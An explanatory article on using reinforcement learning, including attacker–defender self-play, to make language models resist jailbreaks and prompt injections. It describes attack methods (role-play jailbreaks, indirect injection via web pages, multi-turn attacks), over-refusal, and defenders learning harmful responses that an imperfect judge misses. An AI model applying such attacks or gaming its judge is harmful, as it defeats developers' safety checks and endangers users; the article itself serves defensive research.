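# Using reinforcement learning to defend language models against adversarial prompts

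## Adversarial prompts, reinforcement learning and the two places to defend

A large language model is a program that predicts text. The companies that release these models train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. An adversarial prompt is an input written to defeat this further training by making the model break its rules or abandon its task. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Chatbot developers first used it mainly to produce answers that people liked better. It is now also a main way of making models resist adversarial prompts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at OpenAI for this purpose, on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

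### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. For example, a model that is forbidden to swear will refuse a direct request for swear words, but may produce them when asked to write a scene in which a sailor injures his foot. Wallace and colleagues list rewording, fictional role-play and indirection as typical methods. Developers worry about more serious content than swearing, including help with self-harm and with biological, chemical or computer attacks.

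In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions with a message. Those instructions are usually in the system message, which an application's operator places before the conversation. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which the system message contains a PIN and an order not to reveal it, and the user asks for the PIN. The injection succeeds if the user adds that the order has lapsed and the model then reveals the PIN.

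In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it for any model reading the page to put the PIN in the summary. Models that work as agents are especially exposed because they read mail and files and call other programs, and a stranger can put text in any of those sources.

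Usage in the field is not uniform. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a long report on attacks against machine learning, treated jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The difference matters for training. A jailbroken answer is bad because of what it contains, whoever asked for it. A four-digit PIN is innocuous as content, and the fault in revealing it lies in whose instruction the model followed. (The order of priority among system, developer, user and tool messages goes by the name of the instruction hierarchy.)

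### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. InstructGPT, the model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern, and ChatGPT followed it closely.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), about ten thousand examples were enough in the early recipe.

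Next the developers build a reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second network learns to give each response a number that accounts for the choices. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, write out the usual loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

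Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the annotator prefers $y_c$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if $y_c$ scores two points higher, it is about 88 per cent. When the prompt is malicious, annotators prefer a refusal, so the reward model learns to score refusals higher than compliance on such prompts.

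The last step, policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training now counts as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and the aim is to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, and $x$ is a prompt drawn from it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with weights $\theta$ that training adjusts. For each prompt, it gives a probability distribution over possible responses. The response $y$ is sampled from this distribution, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses, and the second is an average over prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning.

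The remaining term penalizes the policy for drifting away from that copy, the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model refuses a request half the time and the policy has come to refuse it nine times in ten. If refusal and compliance are the only two responses, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is 0.015 units of reward, far less than the 0.4 gain in average reward if a refusal earns 1 and compliance 0.

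Training penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without that penalty, the policy will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert mentions confident padding, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model favours them.

The objective leaves open how to adjust the weights. Policy-gradient algorithms sample responses, score them, and push up the probability of those that did better than expected. "Better than expected" has a name, the advantage, and computing it requires some estimate of what to expect. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains another network for that, often about as big as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses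 to one prompt, scores them as $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the response gets this same value, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update.

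When the formula is applied to an attack, a response can earn 1 if it resists and 0 if it gives in. If six of eight sampled responses resist, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each resisting response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If seven resist, the single failure gets −2.65. With 64 samples, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, a single failure gets −7.9. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore puts great weight on rare outcomes. Lambert treats this as a bias, which some variants of GRPO remove by leaving out the division, though he adds that such lopsided groups can be the most useful to learn from. The division may be worth keeping in safety training, where one failure in 64 is exactly what an attacker wants to find.

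If all eight responses resist the adversarial prompt, or all eight comply with it, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing further from that prompt.

### Why a high average reward is not robustness

The RLHF objective averages reward over prompts, so it gives no special weight to those on which the policy does worst. Suppose there are 10,000 training prompts, and an acceptable answer earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. A policy that fails on ten prompts has an average reward of 0.999. Fixing all ten failures would raise the average by only 0.001, even though they are the only prompts of the 10,000 that interest an attacker.

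The averaging is not quite the whole trouble, though. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This holds for each prompt separately, however rare. If a harmful response earns one point less than a refusal, and $\beta$ is 0.04, then the ideal policy cuts the odds of the harmful response against the refusal by a factor of $e^{25}$, around seventy billion. So with a correct reward, perfect optimisation and every possible prompt in $D$, ordinary RLHF would leave an attacker almost no way to get a harmful response. Real training meets none of these conditions. $D$ is finite, so the network has to generalise to prompts it has never seen, and an attacker can choose the prompts where it fails to do so.

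Zheng and colleagues largely blame $D$. Most of its prompts are written by hand or generated by simple rules, and neither source can cover what users will type or keep up with the policy's changing weaknesses. They argue that the prompts should track those weaknesses. Adding a batch of known attacks has limited benefit. Wallace and colleagues report that collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are small enough for models to overfit, so the model learns to resist the patterns in the collection but remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A fixed set of attacks also stops producing any signal in GRPO once the policy beats all of it, because the advantages are then zero. The natural remedy is to keep generating new attacks against the current policy, and to replace the average over prompts with a worst case chosen by an attacker.

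### Fixed demonstrations and the model's own responses

A developer can use supervised fine-tuning to defend a model by collecting attacks, writing a good answer to each and training on the pairs. Guo and colleagues note that this raises the likelihood of fixed samples, whereas reinforcement learning samples the model's own responses and grades them. With reinforcement learning, the developer needs only a way to score answers and does not have to write them. It also corrects mistakes that the model really makes, including half-compliant answers that nobody would have thought to write down as counterexamples. But the model must already resist some of the time, or there is no success to reinforce. This is one reason why supervised training usually still comes first.

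The most dramatic evidence of how much the difference matters comes from outside safety. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a navigation task, in which models were trained with compass directions and then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

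In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The supervised training used STAR-1, a set of worked safety examples derived from DeepSeek-R1. On AttaQ, a benchmark of adversarial questions with safety scores from 0 to 1, it improved a small relative of DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 and IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started higher, so it had less to gain, but it also finished lower. Supervised training on another dataset, SafeChain, made the DeepSeek relative slightly worse on explicit content. In a first comparison, reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts improved the DeepSeek relative in both safety and mathematics, while supervised training made it much safer and left its mathematics about the same.

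This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning improves safety more steadily and does less damage. We can infer little from it about defending against a determined attacker, because the models were small, the questions were fixed in advance, and nobody revised an attack after seeing how the trained models behaved.

OpenAI's o1 was an early production model whose safety training combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, starts from a reasoning model with no safety training. The developers placed the relevant part of the company's safety policy in front of each training prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and filtered out the poor ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest with the policy text removed, so that it had to recall the rules. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning,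 using a reward model that had access to the policy. OpenAI found that o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks than GPT-4o and other competing models of the time, and less prone to refuse harmless requests. The commentator Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomed the result but noted that people had designed those jailbreaks against models that do not reason about a policy, so new ones aimed at the chain of thought were to be expected. Models and attacks have both changed since, but the objection applies to any defence that its makers test only on old attacks.

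### The policy and the detector

Everything so far concerns the policy, the model that writes the answer. A developer can also defend with a detector, a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or adversarial so that the application can block it. Lambert gives Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples. Reinforcement learning can train either model, but answering well and labelling correctly are different tasks, and progress on one does not imply progress on the other.

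### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Wallace and colleagues count per task, so a test case counts as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt on it works. Others count per attempt. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, but a hundred independent attempts per task will succeed on 63 per cent of tasks. Real attempts may not be independent. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on unconnected attempts.

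A low attack success rate is also easy to get, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. The rate doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. In a famous case, users asked early chat models how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program, and received a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone for this, since the choice of training data and the system message also affect what a deployed model refuses.

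Over-refusal is also inadequate as the only measure, because a model that obeys everyone never over-refuses. Reinforcement learning requires measuring both over-refusal and resistance to attacks, since the model can learn any shortcut that the reward permits. If every training task involves guarding a secret, a model can earn full marks by refusing whenever a password appears. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which the system message states that the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. They also reported both measures. On Tensor Trust, a set of password-guarding tasks, their training raised the share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted from 76 to 91 per cent when the rule was in the developer's message. On a version of the tasks where revealing the password was allowed, the score fell only from 91 to 90. If it had fallen to 60, the gain in resistance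 would have mostly reflected a greater tendency to refuse.

The right balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests also depends on how common attacks are. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a model that wrongly refuses one harmless request in a hundred will refuse about ten harmless requests for every attack it receives. Developers can build this trade-off into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward used for GPT-5 that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer therefore earns nothing even if it is useful, and a bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the model trained with this reward was safer on requests of unclear intent and about equally safe on openly malicious ones, and its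 safe answers were more helpful.

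## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

RLHF averages the reward over a fixed set of training prompts. A developer can instead let a second model choose the prompts, and reward that model when the first one does badly. Write $\pi$ for the defender, $\mu$ for the attacker (a probability distribution over prompts) and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, as before. The aim is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

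The attacker picks prompts that lower the reward, and the defender picks responses that raise it. This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Apart from the KL penalty, the only change from the RLHF objective is that $\mu$ replaces the fixed set $D$. The earlier policy that fails on ten of 10,000 prompts has an average reward of 0.999, but an attacker that knows those ten will send only them, and the average drops to 0. Fixing nine of them does not raise the average, because the attacker can still send the tenth.

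### From image classifiers to language models

The idea is older than chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers on the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,c)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $c$ its correct label, $L$ the classifier's loss and $\delta$ a change to the pixels. The inner maximisation is the attack: it looks for the change that confuses the network most. The outer minimisation trains the network on the images so altered. The set $S$ contains the changes that the attacker may make, typically those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of 89 per cent, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46.

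If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no attack in $S$ works, but this guarantee does not cover attacks outside $S$.

Language makes both halves of the problem harder. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no obvious small set $S$ of allowed changes to an ordinary request. Mądry and colleagues found their attacks by changing pixels slightly along the gradient of the loss, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. The attacker is therefore itself a language model, which learns by reinforcement learning to write prompts that work.

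Zheng and colleagues built an attacker and a defender in 2024 from Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the defender for 200 steps with PPO, then the attacker for 400, and kept alternating between the two. The attacker rewrote existing harmful prompts to make them more effective. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the response was to be safe. The attacker also received a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones, which the researchers measured by shared word sequences and similarity in meaning.

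On 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's collection of successful human attacks, the attack success rate, counted per prompt, was 10.9 per cent after ordinary RLHF, 9.3 after the game without the bonus and 4.5 after the game with it, all with the same number of training steps. On less common kinds of jailbreak, which the attacker had not practised, the rates were 16.7, 15.4 and 10.4 per cent. So the game by itself did little, and most of the improvement came from the bonus, which made the attacker vary its prompts. Without it, the attacker tended to settle on one pattern, which limited what the defender could learn. In the published examples, the attacker asks about the same crime whether the original prompt concerned drugs or explosives. The defender's published scores all come from harmful prompts, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain was over-refusal.

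### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this game with a method called Self-RedTeam. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a bare refusal, which is safe but useless. The paper motivates the method by proving that at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt.

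1. Let $V$ be the average reward at equilibrium. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so $V$ is at least 0.
2. Suppose the defender's average reward on some prompt $x_0$ were below 0. The attacker could switch to sending $x_0$ every time, and the average reward would fall below 0, hence below $V$. At equilibrium no switch helps the attacker either, so there is no such prompt.

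The argument covers prompts that the attacker never sends. It is enough that the attacker could send them.

Each step relies on an assumption that may not hold in real training. One is that the judge is correct. In the theorem, "safe" means only that $r$ is not negative. If the judge mistakenly gives a harmful response a positive score such as 0.3, as learned judges sometimes do, an equilibrium may contain that response, and training gives the attacker no incentive to find it.

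The proof also assumes that the attacker can produce any prompt. A trained attacker is more limited, because it rewrites seed prompts, the KL penalty keeps it close to its reference model, and in this game it sends a single message. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restate the game with a limited class of permitted attackers, and the guarantee then covers attackers in that class. This class limits the guarantee as the set $S$ does, but nobody can specify exactly what it includes.

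Liu and colleagues state explicitly that they describe a property of an equilibrium and do not prove that training reaches one. Zheng and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, but their theorem assumes that each player optimises perfectly in every round, and it applies to the average of all $T$ defenders, not the last one. The average and the last defender can differ greatly if, for example, learning to resist one trick makes the defender forget how to resist another. The attacker can then keep switching between the two tricks as the defender adapts to each. Averaged over the rounds, the defender resists each trick half the time, but the last defender, which is the one a company would release, is vulnerable to one of them.

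Even at a perfect equilibrium, the defender can still produce harmful responses, because the proof concerns average rewards and a language model samples its responses. For example, the defender might answer a prompt with a response worth 0.5 nine times in ten and a harmful one worth −1 one time in ten. The average reward is $0.9\times0.5-0.1\times1=+0.35$, well above 0, but an attacker who sends the prompt ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

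Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, raised this objection and proposed a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender can always give a refusal worth at least 0, so a best reply puts no probability on any response worth less than 0. Every response the defender can produce is therefore safe, not just the average response.

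The proof is correct, but it assumes most of what a developer would like to know. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the defender already gives best replies to the prompts the attacker sends, so rare harmful responses can remain only on prompts it doesn't send. Wen and colleagues rule these out by requiring best replies to those prompts too. A defender that met this requirement would not need an attacker in training. The attacker is useful because a real network falls short of the requirement and improves only where training exposes a failure. A language model also gives some probability to nearly every string, so training can at best make harmful responses very unlikely.

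And a model that refuses everything satisfies both theorems. Usefulness has to come from the way the researchers set up the game.

### Self-RedTeam step by step

In Self-RedTeam, a single model acts as both attacker and defender, under different instructions. Liu and colleagues chose this design to avoid holding two models in memory and to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots.

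Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half benign, from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged. The other half go to the model in its attacking role as seeds. It has to turn a harmful seed into a stealthier request with the same intent, and a benign seed into a request that looks suspicious but is innocent. The benign seeds are meant to prevent over-refusal.

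The attacker reasons privately before writing its prompt. The defender sees the prompt but not the attacker's reasoning, and also reasons privately before responding. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, reads the prompt and response without either side's reasoning and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

The labels determine two reward terms. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. The attacker receives the negative of both terms. With each amount set to 1, the totals are as follows.

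| WildGuard's label for the prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

A refusal never scores below 0 here, as the theorem requires. But the table's last row departs from the theorem. It also gives 0 to a harmful answer when WildGuard classifies the prompt as benign, so a score of 0 no longer implies a safe response. In the second row, a harmless, helpful reply to a harmful request scores lower than a flat refusal, the opposite of the preference that OpenAI built into the reward for GPT-5.

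Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format of reasoning and then an answer. The attacker earns a faithfulness reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and is penalised otherwise. This keeps the mix of harmful and benign prompts balanced. However, an attacker that disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it benign earns neither the faithfulness reward nor any reward from the game. The defender therefore practises mostly on attacks that WildGuard can recognise.

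To turn rewards into updates, Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE++, an algorithm that does without PPO's second network. For the token at position $t$ of an output, the raw advantage is

$$A_t=R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

that is, the total reward $R$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model over the rest of the output, with $\beta=0.01$. The algorithm then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, as GRPO does, but it takes both from the whole batch, so a prompt that the defender always handles well still has some effect on training.

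They compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each role, and found this critical. A simple example suggests why. If the winner of each exchange gets +2, the loser gets −2, and the defender wins 90% of the time, a mean shared by both roles would be 0. Each failed attack would then get an advantage of −1 and each successful one +1, so 90% of the attacker's updates would make the attack it had just written less likely. With separate means and standard deviations, a failed attack gets −0.33 and a successful one +3, so the attacker learns mainly from its rare successes. Likewise, the defender learns mainly from its rare failures.

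Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues simultaneously trained them with a supervised loss on 30,000 harmless requests and responses that the original model had written. Each run lasted 200 steps and took between two and four hours on four H200 processors.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an "abliterated" copy of that Llama, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The attacks in the table are ready-made jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, with one response to each. The harmless requests come from the same dataset and resemble jailbreaks. AlpacaEval 2 tests general helpfulness by having a judge model compare responses with those of a GPT-4 model. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

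| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

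These reductions are large, and over-refusal rose only modestly, except in the abliterated model, which came to refuse nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. But the trained models are still far from secure. More than a third of the attacks on a fixed list succeeded against the best Qwen model, even though nobody had adapted them to it.

To find out how much the attacker contributed, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training the defender alone with the supervised loss reduced attack success from 74.2 per cent to 50.5, and self-play with the same loss reduced it to 37.2. Without the supervised loss, attack success was 51.4 per cent for the defender trained alone and 27.2 for self-play, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.9 per cent to 22.5 and 21.0, respectively. The supervised loss thus restored conversational ability but made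 the self-play defender less safe.

The advantage of self-play depends on the benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and for Llama, it shows mainly on WildJailbreak and on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that comes with the judge. On HarmBench, a separate collection of attacks, Qwen scored 16.1 per cent after self-play and 15.9 when trained alone, and Llama scored 14.4 and 13.7. On DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of well-known role-play jailbreaks, self-play was slightly worse for all three models. The gains are clearest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds.

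The comparison also does not separate the effect of an attacker that keeps adapting from the effect of simply including jailbreak-like prompts in training. According to the paper's description of its data, the defenders trained alone received only the plain requests, with no rewritten ones.

Wen and colleagues compared a frozen attacker with one that kept learning, using their own method, which trains separate attacker and defender models in turns. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender resisted attacks better when the attacker was frozen after its initial training, with an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 12.7 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent when the attacker kept learning. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, while the other defender answered 95 per cent. Its AlpacaEval win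 rate was also lower, at 23.5 per cent compared with 33.2. In this comparison, the adapting attacker improved the balance between resistance and helpfulness, but not resistance itself. A likely reason is that the attacker is also rewarded for provoking refusals of harmless requests, so it keeps finding cases where the defender is too cautious as well as attacks that succeed.

### What happens to the attacker

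The evidence that training both sides helps is stronger for the attacker than for the defender. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play, in which the defender also learned. They took about 250 attacks from late in each training run and had GPT-4o classify them using a published list of 35 tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of the attacks used the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8 per cent.

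They summarise the spread as an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ is the entropy of the shares $p_k$. Four tactics used equally often would give exactly 4. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, and the attacker trained against a fixed defender scored 1.9. The difference arises because a trick that works once against a fixed defender keeps working, so training gives the attacker no incentive to learn another.

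This may also explain why Zheng's team saw a narrow range of attacks in 2024, despite training the attacker and defender against each other. Their attacker trained for 400 steps at a time against a frozen defender, twice as long as an entire Self-RedTeam run. Self-play still does not guarantee varied attacks, and later methods add safeguards against repetition. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which adds an evaluator as a third role, penalises the attacker for lack of diversity, and OpenAI's GPT-Red trains its attacker against a set of different defenders at once.

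Using one model for both roles is more controversial. When Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from Llama, it had refused to write one in 25 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent or less for the Qwen models, because the defender's habit of refusing had carried over to the attacker. Wen and colleagues object that training for the two roles pushes the same weights in opposite directions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add that a model able to write attacks on request is unsafe to use as a defender. They also doubt that the game should be zero-sum, since an attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Liu and colleagues partly agree, and recommend extra safeguards around the finished model to stop people from using it as an attacker. Papers such as *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) still use a single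 model.

### Costs and rival methods

Self-play without the supervised loss took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training the defender alone, which roughly matches the 50 per cent increase in training samples from the attacker's turns. With the supervised loss, self-play took about 15 per cent longer for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and no extra time for Llama.

It is less clear how much general ability the models lose. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent, though training the defender alone also lowered it, to 22.6. The Qwen models scored about the same on that test but worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions about format and length. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 80.4 to 74.3 per cent on IFEval, and Llama fell from 77.3 to 69.3. However, when Wen and colleagues tested the released 14-billion model themselves,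 its score fell only from 80.1 to 79.7.

Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two defences that work on a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce something harmful.

Latent adversarial training gave the lowest attack success rates, including 2.3 per cent on HarmBench for Llama. But the trained Llama answered only 0.4 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 92.4 per cent, which makes it useless as an assistant. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 55 per cent of them.

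Circuit breakers did not measurably help Qwen, whose attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 86.4 per cent before and 86.5 after. They worked much better on Llama, a result the paper's main text passes over. There they cut attack success to 10.5 per cent on HarmBench and 5.0 per cent on DAN, compared with 13.8 and 21.3 per cent for self-play with the supervised loss, and left the AlpacaEval score intact. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak, at 19.2 per cent against 31.2. Liu and colleagues can fairly claim that their method carried over from Llama to Qwen without retuning, while circuit breakers did not.

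### Attacks that adapt, and the question of the judge

The benchmarks so far are all static, but Liu and colleagues also tried three attacks that respond to the defender. In PAIR, an attacking model refines a single prompt after each refusal. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8 per cent before training to 10.8 per cent after. The success rate of AutoDAN, which develops prompts by mutation and selection, fell from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent.

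Self-RedTeam's training protected less well against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88 to 62 per cent for the smallest Qwen and from 76 to 66 for the largest, but only from 88 to 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The test used 50 harmful tasks with ten plans of attack for each. If the rate counts tasks, as seems likely from the round numbers, the 7-billion model went from 44 broken tasks to 40, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming on the released 7-billion model and found a similarly small drop, from 94.9 per cent of tasks before training to 89.9 after, while the share of individual prompts that worked barely changed, from 50.7 per cent to 50.4. This weakness reflects the theorem's limit on permitted attackers. The attacker in Self-RedTeam sends only one message, so the defender never practised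 against attacks that span several turns.

WildGuard supplies the reward and also scores many of the tests, so a defender might have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three replies. First, they retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and it still improved greatly when scored by WildGuard, with attack success on WildJailbreak at 44.1 per cent. Second, they used other judges to score PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming. Third, four of the benchmarks come with their own labels, and they report that the method improved results on all four.

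The reply about the second judge is the best of these. The one about labels is weaker than it seems. On one of the four, StrongREJECT, Llama's rate of safe responses fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.8 per cent. The labels also describe the prompts, and according to the paper, a classifier still judges whether each response was harmful or a refusal.

Wen and colleagues ran a more informative outside test, scoring the released Qwen models with Qwen3Guard. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 70.1 to 44.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 58.3 to 40.2 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. These gains are substantial, though smaller than those originally reported, and Wen and colleagues had a competing method to promote, which they had trained using Qwen3Guard. Overfitting to WildGuard therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, though it may explain some of it.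 On DAN, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0 to 22.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, but Wen and colleagues found almost no change, from 32.7 to 32.3 per cent. Differences in the released model or the test settings could explain part of this discrepancy, but nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects from that of the judge.

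## Rewards given by learned judges

WildGuard's possible errors cast doubt on Self-RedTeam's test scores. A judge's errors matter even more in training, because the defender learns only from the judge's scores. For example, suppose the defender gives eight responses to one attack, six of them refusals and two harmful. The judge gives each refusal 1 and one harmful response 0, but misclassifies the other harmful response as safe and gives it 1. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33. GRPO therefore assigns an advantage of −2.65 to the harmful response that the judge detected and +0.38 to each of the others, including the one it missed. The update makes the missed response more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the defender learns to avoid the kinds of harmful response that the judge detects, but it may keep producing the rest.

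A judge can also be right about every response and still teach the defender nothing.

### Attacks that the defender never resists

Suppose that the defender complies with an attack in all eight responses, and the judge correctly scores each of them 0. As in any group with equal rewards, every advantage is 0. The attack has worked eight times out of eight and the weights do not move. If one response resists and scores 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. That response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a single lucky refusal is enough to start the learning. (These figures divide by eight in computing the standard deviation, as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) does. Some programs divide by seven, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

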